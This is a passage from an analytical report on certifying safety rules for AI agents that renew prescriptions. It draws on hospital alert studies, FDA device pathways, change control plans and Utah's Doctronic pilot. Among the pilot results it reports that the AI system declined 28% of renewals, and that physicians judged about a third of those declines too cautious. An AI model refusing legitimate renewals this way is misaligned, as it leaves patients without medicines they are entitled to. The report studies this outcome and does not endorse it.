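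The paper reports an AUC of 0.98, which is the probability that a passing configuration scores higher than a failing one, with ties counting as half. Eight failures and four passes make 32 pairs. The passing configuration scored higher in 31 and tied in one, which gives 31.5 out of 32. The ranking is good, but it covers only 12 configurations, which differed a great deal. The exams were also only ten turns long, so an agent that completed one without a failure could still fail 26% of the time, by the exact version of the formula above.

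A larger run covered 10,000 turns in 1,000 sessions. A language model classified 41.79% of the turns as defective. The rate was 65.74% with the basic context and 17.84% with the fuller one, and it hardly differed between healthcare and finance.

| Model | Defective turns, basic context | Defective turns, fuller context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 98.44% | 52.13% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 49.79% | 0.54% |
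| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.98% | 0.84% |

These rates come from tests with deliberate traps and do not estimate how often the agents would fail in ordinary use. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the test software, and the models tested are well behind current ones. The fuller context improved the instructions, reference material, tool definitions and guardrails at once, so nobody can tell how much the guardrails contributed. Still, the weakest model failed about half the time in conditions where the other two almost never did. A supplier that tests its ruleset with one agent learns little about how the ruleset will perform with another, so a certificate should name the agent tested.

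### Silent running beside human decisions

In silent running, the gate receives real requests and records what it would have decided, while people still make the decisions. For a month, the clinic's staff could renew prescriptions as usual and then compare their decisions with the gate's. This is the first test that uses the clinic's own data. It would show, for example, whether R4 escalates amlodipine patients who need no potassium test, or whether the medicine list arrives empty for patients who joined last week.

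Replaying old records is a version that takes less work. Yu and colleagues ran their rules over recorded conversations from agents that had worked without a gate, and flagged any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a given tool in conversations that went well. They found the inverted rule about overdue telephone bills this way. The method flagged nothing for the airline or the shop, although one rule would have refused five of the six successful calls to its tool, and the recordings contained no successful calls for checking another. The researchers describe the method as a screening result, not a certificate.

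Comparing the gate's decisions with people's is difficult because people make mistakes too. If the gate blocks a prescription renewal that a clinician approved, either could be wrong. A second clinician should decide, preferably without knowing which decision was the gate's. Someone also has to review a sample of the cases in which the gate and the clinician agreed, since both may have missed the same drug interaction.

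Dangerous cases are rare, which limits what a short trial can establish. If 1% of renewals are unsafe, a clinic with 100 renewals a day needs about 300 days to see 300 unsafe ones, enough to support a missed-block rate of at most 1%. The physician review of Doctronic's first 250 renewals in Utah has the same limit. Even with no errors, it would have supported only a claim that the error rate was at most about 1.2%. Silent running is therefore much better at finding false blocks, which show up within days, than missed blocks.

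Silent running also cannot show what happens after a block, because Dennis gets whatever the clinician decided. Once the gate is live, the agent might try again with a different dose, or Dennis might give up and stop taking his tablets. Clinicians may also review the first 20 escalations carefully and the next 2,000 much less carefully.

### Monitoring in use

After launch, the deployer can track how often each rule fires, how often staff reverse it, and what patients complain about. A sudden change often points to a fault. If R3 normally blocks 30 renewals a week and then blocks none, the feed of medicine lists has probably failed.

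Hospitals already look for such faults in the alerts on their record systems. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes several. An alert about suicide risk responded to diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list, when it should have used the reason for admission. Another alert, meant for hospital admissions, fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Both designs looked reasonable on paper but did not fit how staff worked.

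Staff and patients notice false blocks, but a missed block looks like any other approved action. In the calculation above, 50 of the 94,100 actions that the gate allowed were unsafe. A reviewer would have to check about 5,500 randomly chosen allowed actions for a 95% chance of finding even one of the 50. Reviewers can improve the odds by concentrating on risky groups, such as patients who take several drugs, or by looking for allowed renewals that were soon followed by a hospital admission. Even then, the clinic learns of the failure after the patient has taken the drug.

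Comparing deployers can help test a ruleset, though the results need careful interpretation. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* examined pumps that warn or stop a nurse when a dose exceeds a programmed limit. Hospitals whose staff used the limits about equally often had very different rates of alerts and overrides, which the study attributes to differences in how each hospital set up its limits. A supplier who saw only the average across hospitals would miss these differences.

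### What hospital prescribing alerts show about bought-in rules

American hospitals have bought safety rules from outside suppliers for many years. A typical hospital runs a record system from one company and installs in it a database of drug rules from another. When a doctor orders a drug, the system checks the order for interactions, allergies and excessive doses, and displays an alert if it finds a problem. The hospital decides which alerts to switch on. The record system company's role is much like an agent developer's, the database company's is like a ruleset supplier's, and the hospital's is like a deployer's. However, a doctor can usually ignore an alert, while a gate can stop an action outright.

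The best evidence comes from a test run by the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that large employers founded to improve hospital safety. The hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its live system. A prescriber orders drugs for these patients, including many that would cause serious harm, and records every alert. Most of the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The score is the share of dangerous orders that set off a correct alert. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on them. Hospitals get slightly different versions so that they cannot copy each other's answers.

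*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of test results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, when the systems still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. They caught 98.4% of orders that clashed with a recorded allergy, but only 33.2% of those made dangerous by the patient's diagnosis. The choice of record system explained 9.9% of the variation between hospitals. Each of the nine leading systems had a perfect score in at least one hospital, so the software could do far better than it did in most hospitals. The hospitals had volunteered for the test, and Classen and colleagues think the rest of the country probably did worse.

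Rules that depend on laboratory results, like the clinic's R4, also did poorly. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) reports that 112 hospitals averaged 52.4% on orders made dangerous by a laboratory result and 32.6% on orders that called for monitoring.

The closest parallel to certifying a ruleset separately is *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests one commercial drug database, Medi-Span, on the Leapfrog test outside any hospital, with every alert switched on. Medi-Span scored 94%. The paper then examines 358 hospitals that used the same product between 2017 and 2019.

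| Type of dangerous order | Product at factory settings | Average of hospitals using it, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Interaction between drugs | 100% | 78.0% |
| Wrong route (for example, into the spine instead of a vein) | 50% | 95.3% |
| Potentially fatal orders of any type | 100% | 81.2% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

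Individual hospitals' overall scores ranged from 24.2% to 100%. The choice of record system explained about 0.1% of the variation. Scores also varied among hospitals that shared both a record system and a drug database. On the 2024 test, they ranged from 69% to 93% in one such group of 17 hospitals and from 26% to 89% in another group of 16. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and that company has an interest in tracing poor results to its customers. But Classen and colleagues found the same pattern across many products, and the wrong-route result is not favorable to the company. Many hospitals prevent wrong-route errors by removing the dangerous option from the order form, so local changes can also make a product safer.

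Some of the gap comes from missing data. The database contains alerts for drugs that harm a fetus, but they cannot fire without a current pregnancy status, which most hospitals struggle to keep in the record. A supplier that added the missing pregnancy rule to the clinic's ruleset would face the same problem.

Hospitals also switch alerts off because there are too many. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examines 101,492 allergy alerts at one Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that prescribers at another hospital overrode 92% of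 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

An override does not prove the alert was wrong. In Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, and Masud and colleagues suggest that some may have been clicking through out of habit. The false-block calculation shows how this habit can form. If only 16% of blocks are right, a clinician who approves everything the gate sends them will be correct 84% of the time, but will also approve all 950 unsafe actions the gate had blocked.

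A certificate for Medi-Span at factory settings would have been accurate but would have given a hospital's patients very little information. The same would be true of a certificate for a safety ruleset that the deployer is free to change. To be more informative, the certificate would have to state which rules the deployer may not switch off, how far the deployer may move each threshold, and what data the gate must receive. It would also have to report false blocks at those settings, because a deployer that gets too many will start switching rules off.

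The deployer would still need to test its own installation. This is practical, since most hospitals finish the Leapfrog test in two to three hours and almost 3,000 took it in 2024. Classen and colleagues recommend repeating such a test at least once a year or after upgrades. A ruleset supplier or a certifier could write a similar set of cases for each kind of agent and vary it between customers.

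Somebody also has to set the pass mark. According to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital meets the standard if prescribers enter at least 85% of drug orders by computer and the system alerts them to at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors. A hospital can meet this standard while its system misses four in ten dangerous test orders. Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that the share of hospitals meeting the standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025. In a hospital, a doctor has chosen the drug and a pharmacist usually checks it, so the alert is one safeguard among several. An agent that renews prescriptions without a clinician may have only the gate as a safeguard, and a 60% pass mark would be far too low for it.

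## Approval by a public authority

Unlike Leapfrog, which can give a hospital a poor score, a public authority can stop the hospital from using the software. In the United States, the FDA and the states both have that power over an agent that prescribes. The FDA regulates medical devices, including software, and the states decide who may practise medicine.

### When software counts as a medical device

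Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whether it runs in a pacemaker or on a phone. In 2016 Congress made several exceptions, including one for software that advises health professionals, known as clinical decision support. To qualify, the software must work from ordinary medical information, not from scans or signals such as a heart trace. It must also let the professional review the reasons for each recommendation, so that nobody has to accept it on trust.

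FDA revised its guidance on this exception in January 2026. The guidance considers whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The revision also relaxed FDA's position on software that offers a single recommendation. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if it otherwise qualifies and only one option is clinically appropriate.

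Because of the exception, hospitals can generally buy drug interaction alerts that FDA has never reviewed. R3, the clinic's interaction rule, is advice when it shows a warning to a doctor. But if R3 is used in a gate and passes Ruth's renewal straight to a pharmacy, no professional reviews the prescription, and the exception very likely does not apply. The exception also does not cover software that advises patients directly. A supplier could therefore sell the same file of rules to two customers, and it would be part of a medical device for only one of them.

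### How FDA authorises a finished device

Most low-risk devices go on sale without review. The others take one of three main routes.

| Route | Kind of device | What the maker must show | Target for FDA's own review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device | 90 days |
| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, under controls that later devices must also meet | 150 days |
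| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | 180 days, longer if outside advisers meet |

The review clock stops while the maker answers questions, so the whole process usually takes longer. UpDoc, the insulin app, took the 510(k) route. Innolitics expects that an agent with a narrow task and a supervising clinician could use either of the first two routes.

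Makers usually build their applications on two international standards, which FDA recognises but does not require. The first, ISO 14971, covers risk management. The maker lists the ways the device could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, adds controls, checks that they all work, and keeps collecting information after launch. In the clinic's product, a dangerous rise in potassium would be one hazard, and R3 and R4 would be controls for it.

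IEC 62304 covers how makers develop and maintain software, and it requires more work when a failure could do more harm. The lowest safety class is for software that cannot injure anyone, and the highest is for software that could kill or seriously injure someone. A gate that is the only safeguard against a fatal drug interaction would probably belong in the highest class. The standard also covers components the maker buys from others, even if the maker cannot obtain their development records. The maker must specify what it needs from each component and assess the component's known faults. If a ruleset supplier kept its records secret, each customer would have to do this with little information.

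FDA judges the finished device, not the ruleset inside it. A supplier that sells a ruleset only to device makers counts as a component manufacturer. FDA generally exempts component manufacturers from registration and from its quality system rules, but device makers must vet their suppliers. A supplier that sold the ruleset to hospitals as a medical product in its own right might itself have to apply to FDA.

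### When a change to the rules needs a new application

The maker of a 510(k) device has to file a new application for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a change usually needs no new application if it only restores the device to its cleared specification or only strengthens its cybersecurity. A change usually does need one if it adds or alters a control for a hazard that could cause significant harm.

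A safety ruleset consists largely of such controls. Suppose FDA had cleared the clinic's agent and its five rules as one device. If a coding error made R2 block lisinopril at exactly 40 mg, the maker could fix it and document the fix in its own files. A new rule that escalates renewals for pregnant patients would probably require a new 510(k), even though it makes the product safer. The review would take three months, which is a long time to leave such a gap open. A predetermined change control plan can avoid the delay, but only for changes that FDA has agreed to in advance.

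### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

These procedures rely on the maker being able to specify what a device does and test it against that specification. Users can ask a generative AI device questions its maker never thought of, and it may answer the same question differently each time. FDA asked for advice on this problem in its August 2026 discussion paper. The paper is not guidance, and FDA says on its web page that the paper does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. Covington thinks formal policy could be years away, because the key guidance on AI devices came several years after a similar FDA paper in 2019.

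The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving information, to telling someone what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Innolitics reports several of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy and telling a patient how to adjust their insulin are both only advice, but the first ranks low on consequences and the second ranks high. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The clinic's agent would be at the autonomous end, and its errors would have more than limited consequences, because a wrong renewal of lisinopril can stop a patient's heart. Covington points out that FDA has not matched the grid's regions to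 existing device classes or particular tests, so the grid does not establish what evidence the clinic would need.

FDA is considering two stages of testing before sale, modelled on how doctors are examined and supervised. The first, benchmarking, tests the finished product on large sets of prepared cases. Innolitics lists ten areas, which include recognising emergencies, staying within scope, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Refusing or escalating too often counts as a failure, so the tests would measure false blocks as well as missed ones. The second stage, clinical confirmation, can take five forms: replaying real cases, silent running, trained actors playing patients, clinicians judging real cases, and a forward-looking study, which FDA would not always require. Lenz says the two stages "essentially describe verification and validation" under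 new names. That is only partly true for a ruleset, since a benchmark written by clinicians can also expose a rule that is medically wrong.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* notes that FDA also counts guardrails among the parts of a device that can change. A new release of a supplier's ruleset could therefore count as a change to every device that contains it, even if the underlying models stay the same. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering responses ranging from a note in the maker's quality records to authorisation before the change takes effect. The maker might also repeat the original benchmarks, which would take little work for fixed rules.

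The most contested idea is that FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch captures one version and one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures nobody predicted, and that early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Lenz doubts that FDA would follow through, since the agency has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. For a gate, the trade makes more sense for false blocks than for missed blocks, which are much harder to notice in use.

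FDA asks whether agents need extra checks because they act autonomously over several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. One of the ten benchmark areas already covers agents, and would test whether an agent plans within safe limits, notices when a tool has failed, and stops for a person before doing anything irreversible. A gate could enforce that stop by escalating every irreversible action.

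FDA had received more than 500 competing comments by the October 19 deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the grid but wants FDA to refine it and to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access or discourage investment. It represents both device makers and the companies that supply them with models, and the two groups may disagree about who should have to test a component.

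### Utah's staged approval

Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, by contrast, the state judges what the system does as a matter of professional practice and grants it more independence as evidence comes in. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the Office can only adjust how an existing rule applies to one company, and only if the agency responsible for that rule also signs. An agreement lasts at most 12 months and can be extended up to twice, for 12 months each time. The company may propose its own safety benchmarks, but the state has to approve them and publishes the result.

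| Phase | What physicians review | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | 250 filled prescriptions in a medication group, plus the state's approval |
| 2 | A 10% sample, after the system has decided | The state's judgement of the results |
| 3 | Random samples | The end of the agreement |

Accounts of the second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the 10% figure, but in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Stanford professor Michelle Mello describes a retrospective review of the next 1,000 cases.

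The first threshold has also changed. In January, Medical Economics reported that physicians would review 250 decisions in each drug class. According to the Office, however, the agreement originally let the pilot advance after 250 prescriptions in total, so a class could have moved to the second phase with hardly any of its own renewals reviewed. The Office has since amended the agreement to require 250 in each class.

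Even so, 250 renewals without an error would be consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2% by the 3/n rule, and 78% of such samples would contain no case of a danger that affects one renewal in 1,000. The 1.2% limit applies to the group as a whole. If a group contains ten equally common drugs, each has only 25 reviewed renewals, and a perfect record for one drug would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 11%.

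### What the first results show

The record so far is imperfect. Fierce Healthcare reports the results of the first five months, which the state published in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The system declined to renew in the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 69% of these decisions and called the remaining 31% too cautious.

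The table shows the percentages as numbers of patients per 1,000 requests, assuming that the physicians' final view is correct and that the 69% applies to every case the system declined.

| | Physicians would renew | Physicians would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends renewal | 698 | 22 | 720 |
| System declines | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

On these assumptions, the system would have passed 22 of the 215 requests that physicians wanted to hold, or about 10%, and stopped 11% of those they would have renewed. The 10% is not a rate of dangerous errors, because a physician who asks for more information may simply be careful, and the Utah Department of Commerce reported early in the pilot that Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". Still, the 10% better reflects how the system handles doubtful cases than the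 97% does.

Doctronic's earlier figure was much higher. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the system had matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, according to Techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals*, and Deseret News (2026) repeated a rounded version when the state announced the pilot. The number appears to come from a company study of urgent-care video and phone consultations, which Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes. In that study, the system and the clinicians reached the same diagnosis in only four cases out of five. Choosing a treatment for a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug, so the 99.2% was not evidence about renewals, and the later figure of 91% does not mean the system got worse.

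The new figures call for caution for two better reasons. First, the reviewing physicians work for Doctronic, whereas under FDA's discussion paper they would ideally be independent of the company. Utah has since started an independent review. Second, the physicians judged each case from the information the system had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a drug from another hospital, and the prescription network did not show it, the system and the physician would make the same mistake and be counted as agreeing.

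The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, compares the prescription network's list of dispensed drugs with a full health record, which may also contain laboratory results, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a recent pregnancy, or a note that a specialist has stopped the drug. Before any renewal, the Office considered requiring access to the full record, or a video visit with a clinician for patients without one. It decided that Doctronic should only recommend these steps and document why patients decline. It argued that many adults in Utah have no regular doctor and that pharmacists and telehealth companies already refill prescriptions without a full record.

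The Office also argued that Doctronic's list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a full record would add little. But the same memorandum proposes requiring a blood test on file for chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and current laboratory values for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. These sensible proposals weaken the Office's argument. They also closely resemble the clinic's R4, which means that a public authority has begun to draft individual rules for an agent's gate. The Office has also removed drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

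### The licensing board's objection

According to Fierce Healthcare, the state's medical licensing board complained in its April letter that it learned of the pilot only after the system was live. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians objected to any system that approves renewals without a physician's review at the time, because a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a disease is getting worse or that a drug is causing harm.

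In its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) wrote that the pilot already included many suggested adjustments and guardrails, and promised to involve the board more. It also criticised the board for acting outside its public meetings. The state's strongest answer was that a practitioner was still authorising every renewal, but this applies only to the first phase, and the College objects to what comes after it. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, which now comments on new proposals.

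Doctronic was still in the first phase in August, seven months after launch. The late November version of the Office's FAQ gives the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and describes any continuation as a separate decision. It does not record such a decision or report that any drug group has reached the second phase.

In October, Utah added three pilots to the program that could eventually run without human review of each case, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. One of them lets an AI system write initial prescriptions for acne, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. The system, from the company Nolla Health, may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and it must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.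 At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Nolla can apply for lighter review once physicians agree with at least 95% of the system's decisions and it has missed no hard stop (a rule that must always halt the process) in hundreds of cases.

Setting these conditions comes close to approving a ruleset. The Office now expects any future proposal for new prescriptions to include "deterministic, rules-based guardrails", and it counts failures of those rules separately from ordinary disagreements. The 95% threshold still needs a careful definition. If it applied to Doctronic, the company would fail if only the first physician's opinion counted (91%) and pass if a second physician could overrule the first (97%).

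### Licensing an AI system like a clinician

Some doctors and lawyers would go further and license clinical AI much as states license physicians. FDA's discussion paper cites several such proposals, including a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in the medical journal *JAMA*. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides Utah officials prepared for the licensing board, outlines one version as a hypothesis. FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the licensing division would discipline the system afterwards. The slides also list alternatives, such as keeping AI under a collaborating physician or requiring formal trials.

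Licensing AI systems as doctors are licensed is attractive because nobody can test every question a patient might ask. Medicine cannot test doctors on everything either, so it examines them on a sample of cases and then supervises their practice. But AI systems differ from doctors in several ways. Exams work for people partly because someone who can calculate a difficult dose can usually also read a label, and such skills do not always go together in AI systems. A fault in an AI system affects every patient who meets the same conditions, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. An update can also turn a licensed system into a different one overnight. Finally, the threat of losing a licence deters a doctor, but with software it could deter only the company.

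A licence would also cover the whole agent, which is broader and less precise than a ruleset supplier needs. Fixed rules have no open-ended behaviour to supervise, so a residency would be most useful for checking whether the rules work as intended with the clinic's data and staff.

### Are public authorities the right certifiers?

The best argument for a public certifier is its legal power. Utah can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and state law requires the Office to audit participants. Companies in the acne and physical therapy pilots must report a severe event within 24 hours, after which physicians review every case again. A private certifier could withdraw its certificate, but the clinic could keep using the agent unless a law, a contract or an insurer required the certificate. Utah has also published its agreements, results and reasoning, so outsiders can find the weak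 points in them.

Public authorities are more independent than a certifier that depends on repeat business, but they are not fully neutral. The Utah Office's stated aims are to learn about AI, protect the public and foster innovation, and it chose the company whose pilot it now supervises. The board's complaint is partly about that combination of roles. FDA is more independent of the firms it reviews, although application fees pay for part of its work.

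Staffing is a serious weakness. In its slides, the state asks the board for help with about 40 new proposals, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Call for Reviewers* (2026) seeks outside health professionals to assess applications. New proposals will also go to third-party evaluators approved by the Office. Arnold & Porter reports that FDA may likewise let qualified third parties maintain test data, run part of the assessment or judge the results. Both authorities seem likely to keep the final decision but delegate much of the testing.

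Approval speed depends on the authority. FDA's review times suit products that change once or twice a year better than rules that may need an update within days. Utah has been faster and rewrote Doctronic's conditions during the pilot, but it was supervising only a handful of companies under temporary agreements.

The hardest problem is that device law and medical practice law each cover only part of the subject. FDA judges whether software is safe enough to sell and does not license prescribers. Utah can relax its own prescribing rules but cannot waive federal law, and the Office says its agreements leave FDA's authority untouched. An agent that renews prescriptions by itself falls under both bodies of law. The Associated Press reported in July that neither state nor federal law technically allows an AI program to handle prescriptions, so the pilot depends on Utah's waiver and on FDA not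 intervening. For now, one state office therefore does most of the public checking of both the software and the prescribing. Its decisions apply only in Utah, so a supplier with customers in 20 states might need 20 such agreements. An FDA authorisation would be valid nationwide but would attach to each customer's device.

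## Approving changes in advance: the predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes the changes a device maker expects to make and how it will test and release them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without submitting a new 510(k) and waiting three months, provided it follows the plan exactly.

FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the device statute. Under that section, FDA may clear a plan for a 510(k) device only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker cannot sell an unsafe product on a promise to repair it later. The device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device that the maker compared it with. FDA may require performance standards for the changes, up-to-date labelling,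 and a notice if the changed device does not work as intended.

Under the statute, a company that wants to show that its product resembles a device already on sale must compare it with the version FDA reviewed, not one the maker later changed under a plan. Otherwise, companies could justify new products by comparing them with software that no regulator had examined.

FDA staff said in a webinar that Section 515C applies to all types of devices, not only those that use AI. This matters for safety rulesets because FDA's final guidance on these plans covers only software that uses an AI model, and fixed rules such as the clinic's R1 to R4 do not use one.

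### What goes into a plan

The fullest account of these plans is FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which FDA reissued in August 2025. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their rules, published a shorter document, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (N90). It divides a plan into the same three parts as FDA does: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an impact assessment.

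The description lists each planned change and the reason for it. FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. For example, "Add a drug to R3 when its official label warns against taking it with lisinopril" is specific enough to test, but "Improve the interaction rule" would be too vague. The description also states how often to expect changes, whether a person or the software itself will make them, and whether every customer will get the same version.

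The protocol describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It includes acceptance criteria, the results a change must achieve before release. FDA wants makers to set these in advance and to keep the test data away from the people developing the change. It also wants them to compare the changed device with both the original and the most recent version. Without the original as a reference, small losses could accumulate. If each update were allowed to miss one percentage point more unsafe renewals than the last, ten updates could all pass and together miss ten points more than the original.

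The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. Suppose a plan for the clinic's ruleset would let R4 accept older potassium tests and let R2 accept higher doses of lisinopril. Each change might be acceptable alone, but together they would allow renewals that rely on an old test for a high dose, which is more likely to raise potassium.

All changes must stay within the device's intended use. The clinic's agent renews drugs for high blood pressure, so no plan could extend it to diabetes. FDA gives a less obvious hypothetical example, in which software sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Its maker retrains the software under a plan and discovers that it can now predict instability. The original function works as well as before, but the maker would need a new application to advertise the prediction, because the protocol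 contained no test of it.

### When a change fails, or the plan no longer fits

If a change does not meet its acceptance criteria, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This rule prevents a maker from repeating a test until a bad change passes by chance. A bad change with a 5% chance of passing any one test would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

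The maker cannot substitute an easier test either. In another of FDA's examples, a company plans to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the retraining, but the company cannot use the method it had promised for establishing the correct answers, so it uses a different one. The company must now submit a new application. The clinic's supplier would have the same problem if its plan required two independent clinicians to judge each test case and it could find only one.

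A maker that releases such a change anyway risks seizure of the product or a court order. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the August 2025 guidance still requires a new submission for deviations and for changes outside the plan. FDA (2025) makes an exception in its clearance letter for UpDoc, the insulin app, where it requires a new application only if a deviation leads to a major change in the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The exception is narrow because most changes in a plan could have such an effect, or they would not need to be in it.

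Revising the plan usually needs fresh authorisation too. Otherwise, a maker could approve almost any change by adding it to the plan, or get a failed change through by lowering the pass mark. FDA says it will focus its review on what is new. It may also accept a Special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to a company's own device, which it aims to decide within 30 days.

Other countries treat these plans differently. According to IMDRF, some regulators may allow minor revisions to a plan without authorising it again, while others may not accept such plans at all. Countries also differ on which software changes need approval, and the EU's AI Act has its own rule on pre-determined changes. FDA will consider changes that apply only at one hospital or to one patient if the plan describes the local conditions that justify them, but some regulators may not permit these. A supplier that sells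 one ruleset in several countries might therefore be free to release an update in one country but have to wait for approval in another.

Even in the United States, advance approval leaves much of the judgement to the maker. FDA approves the plan, but the maker runs the tests, decides whether each change has passed and keeps the records, so in effect the maker certifies each update. FDA does not intend to re-examine these changes when the maker later applies for something else. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the maker's quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for design, testing and complaints, which FDA can inspect. If a 510(k) applicant's record shows failures that could seriously endanger health, FDA may refuse to clear its plan.

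### UpDoc, the nearest precedent

FDA received UpDoc's application on September 29, 2025 and cleared the device and its change control plan together 85 days later (K253281). The product combines a conversational agent with fixed dosing rules, so it is the closest authorised example of a system that a safety ruleset would govern.

A patient with type 2 diabetes speaks or types to the agent, which collects blood glucose readings, insulin doses taken, meals and symptoms. The software then calculates the next dose from the clinician's treatment plan. The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting dose, the maximum dose, the glucose target and how the dose should change. Unless the clinician changes the limit, a single adjustment cannot raise or lower the dose by more than 20%. The software can raise the dose every three to ten days, depending on the insulin, and can lower it daily, but repeated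 decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

These rules depend on each other. The 20% limit caps each dose increase but not the total increase. If a patient's glucose stayed high and the dose rose by 20% every three days, 20 units would become about 124 within 30 days. Only the maximum dose, or a clinician who noticed, would stop the rise.

A symptom the patient reports can also lock the app. If the clinician's plan covers the symptom, the app may change the dose, or it may lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan does not cover the symptom, the app always locks, a cautious default like the clinic's rule that blocks any tool the supplier has not considered.

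UpDoc's application compared it with d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing program made by Hygieia. The two calculate doses in similar ways, but d-Nav has patients enter data on a keypad, does not collect symptoms, and raises doses at most once a week. UpDoc submitted software tests, cybersecurity tests, and studies in which patients and clinicians tried to perform the critical tasks, but no clinical study.

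That evidence is stronger for the dose calculation than for the agent's conversation with the patient. A clinician sets the dosing rules, and software tests can check whether the program follows them. But if a patient says their glucose is "one fifteen" and the agent records 150, the program will follow the rules and still calculate the wrong dose. The usability studies may have caught errors like this. FDA concluded that people could use the app without mistakes that would endanger them, but its public summary gives neither the number of participants nor an error rate.

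### What UpDoc may change without asking again

FDA's summary announces six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's own summary also gives five.

| Category | Changes in the plan |
|---|---|
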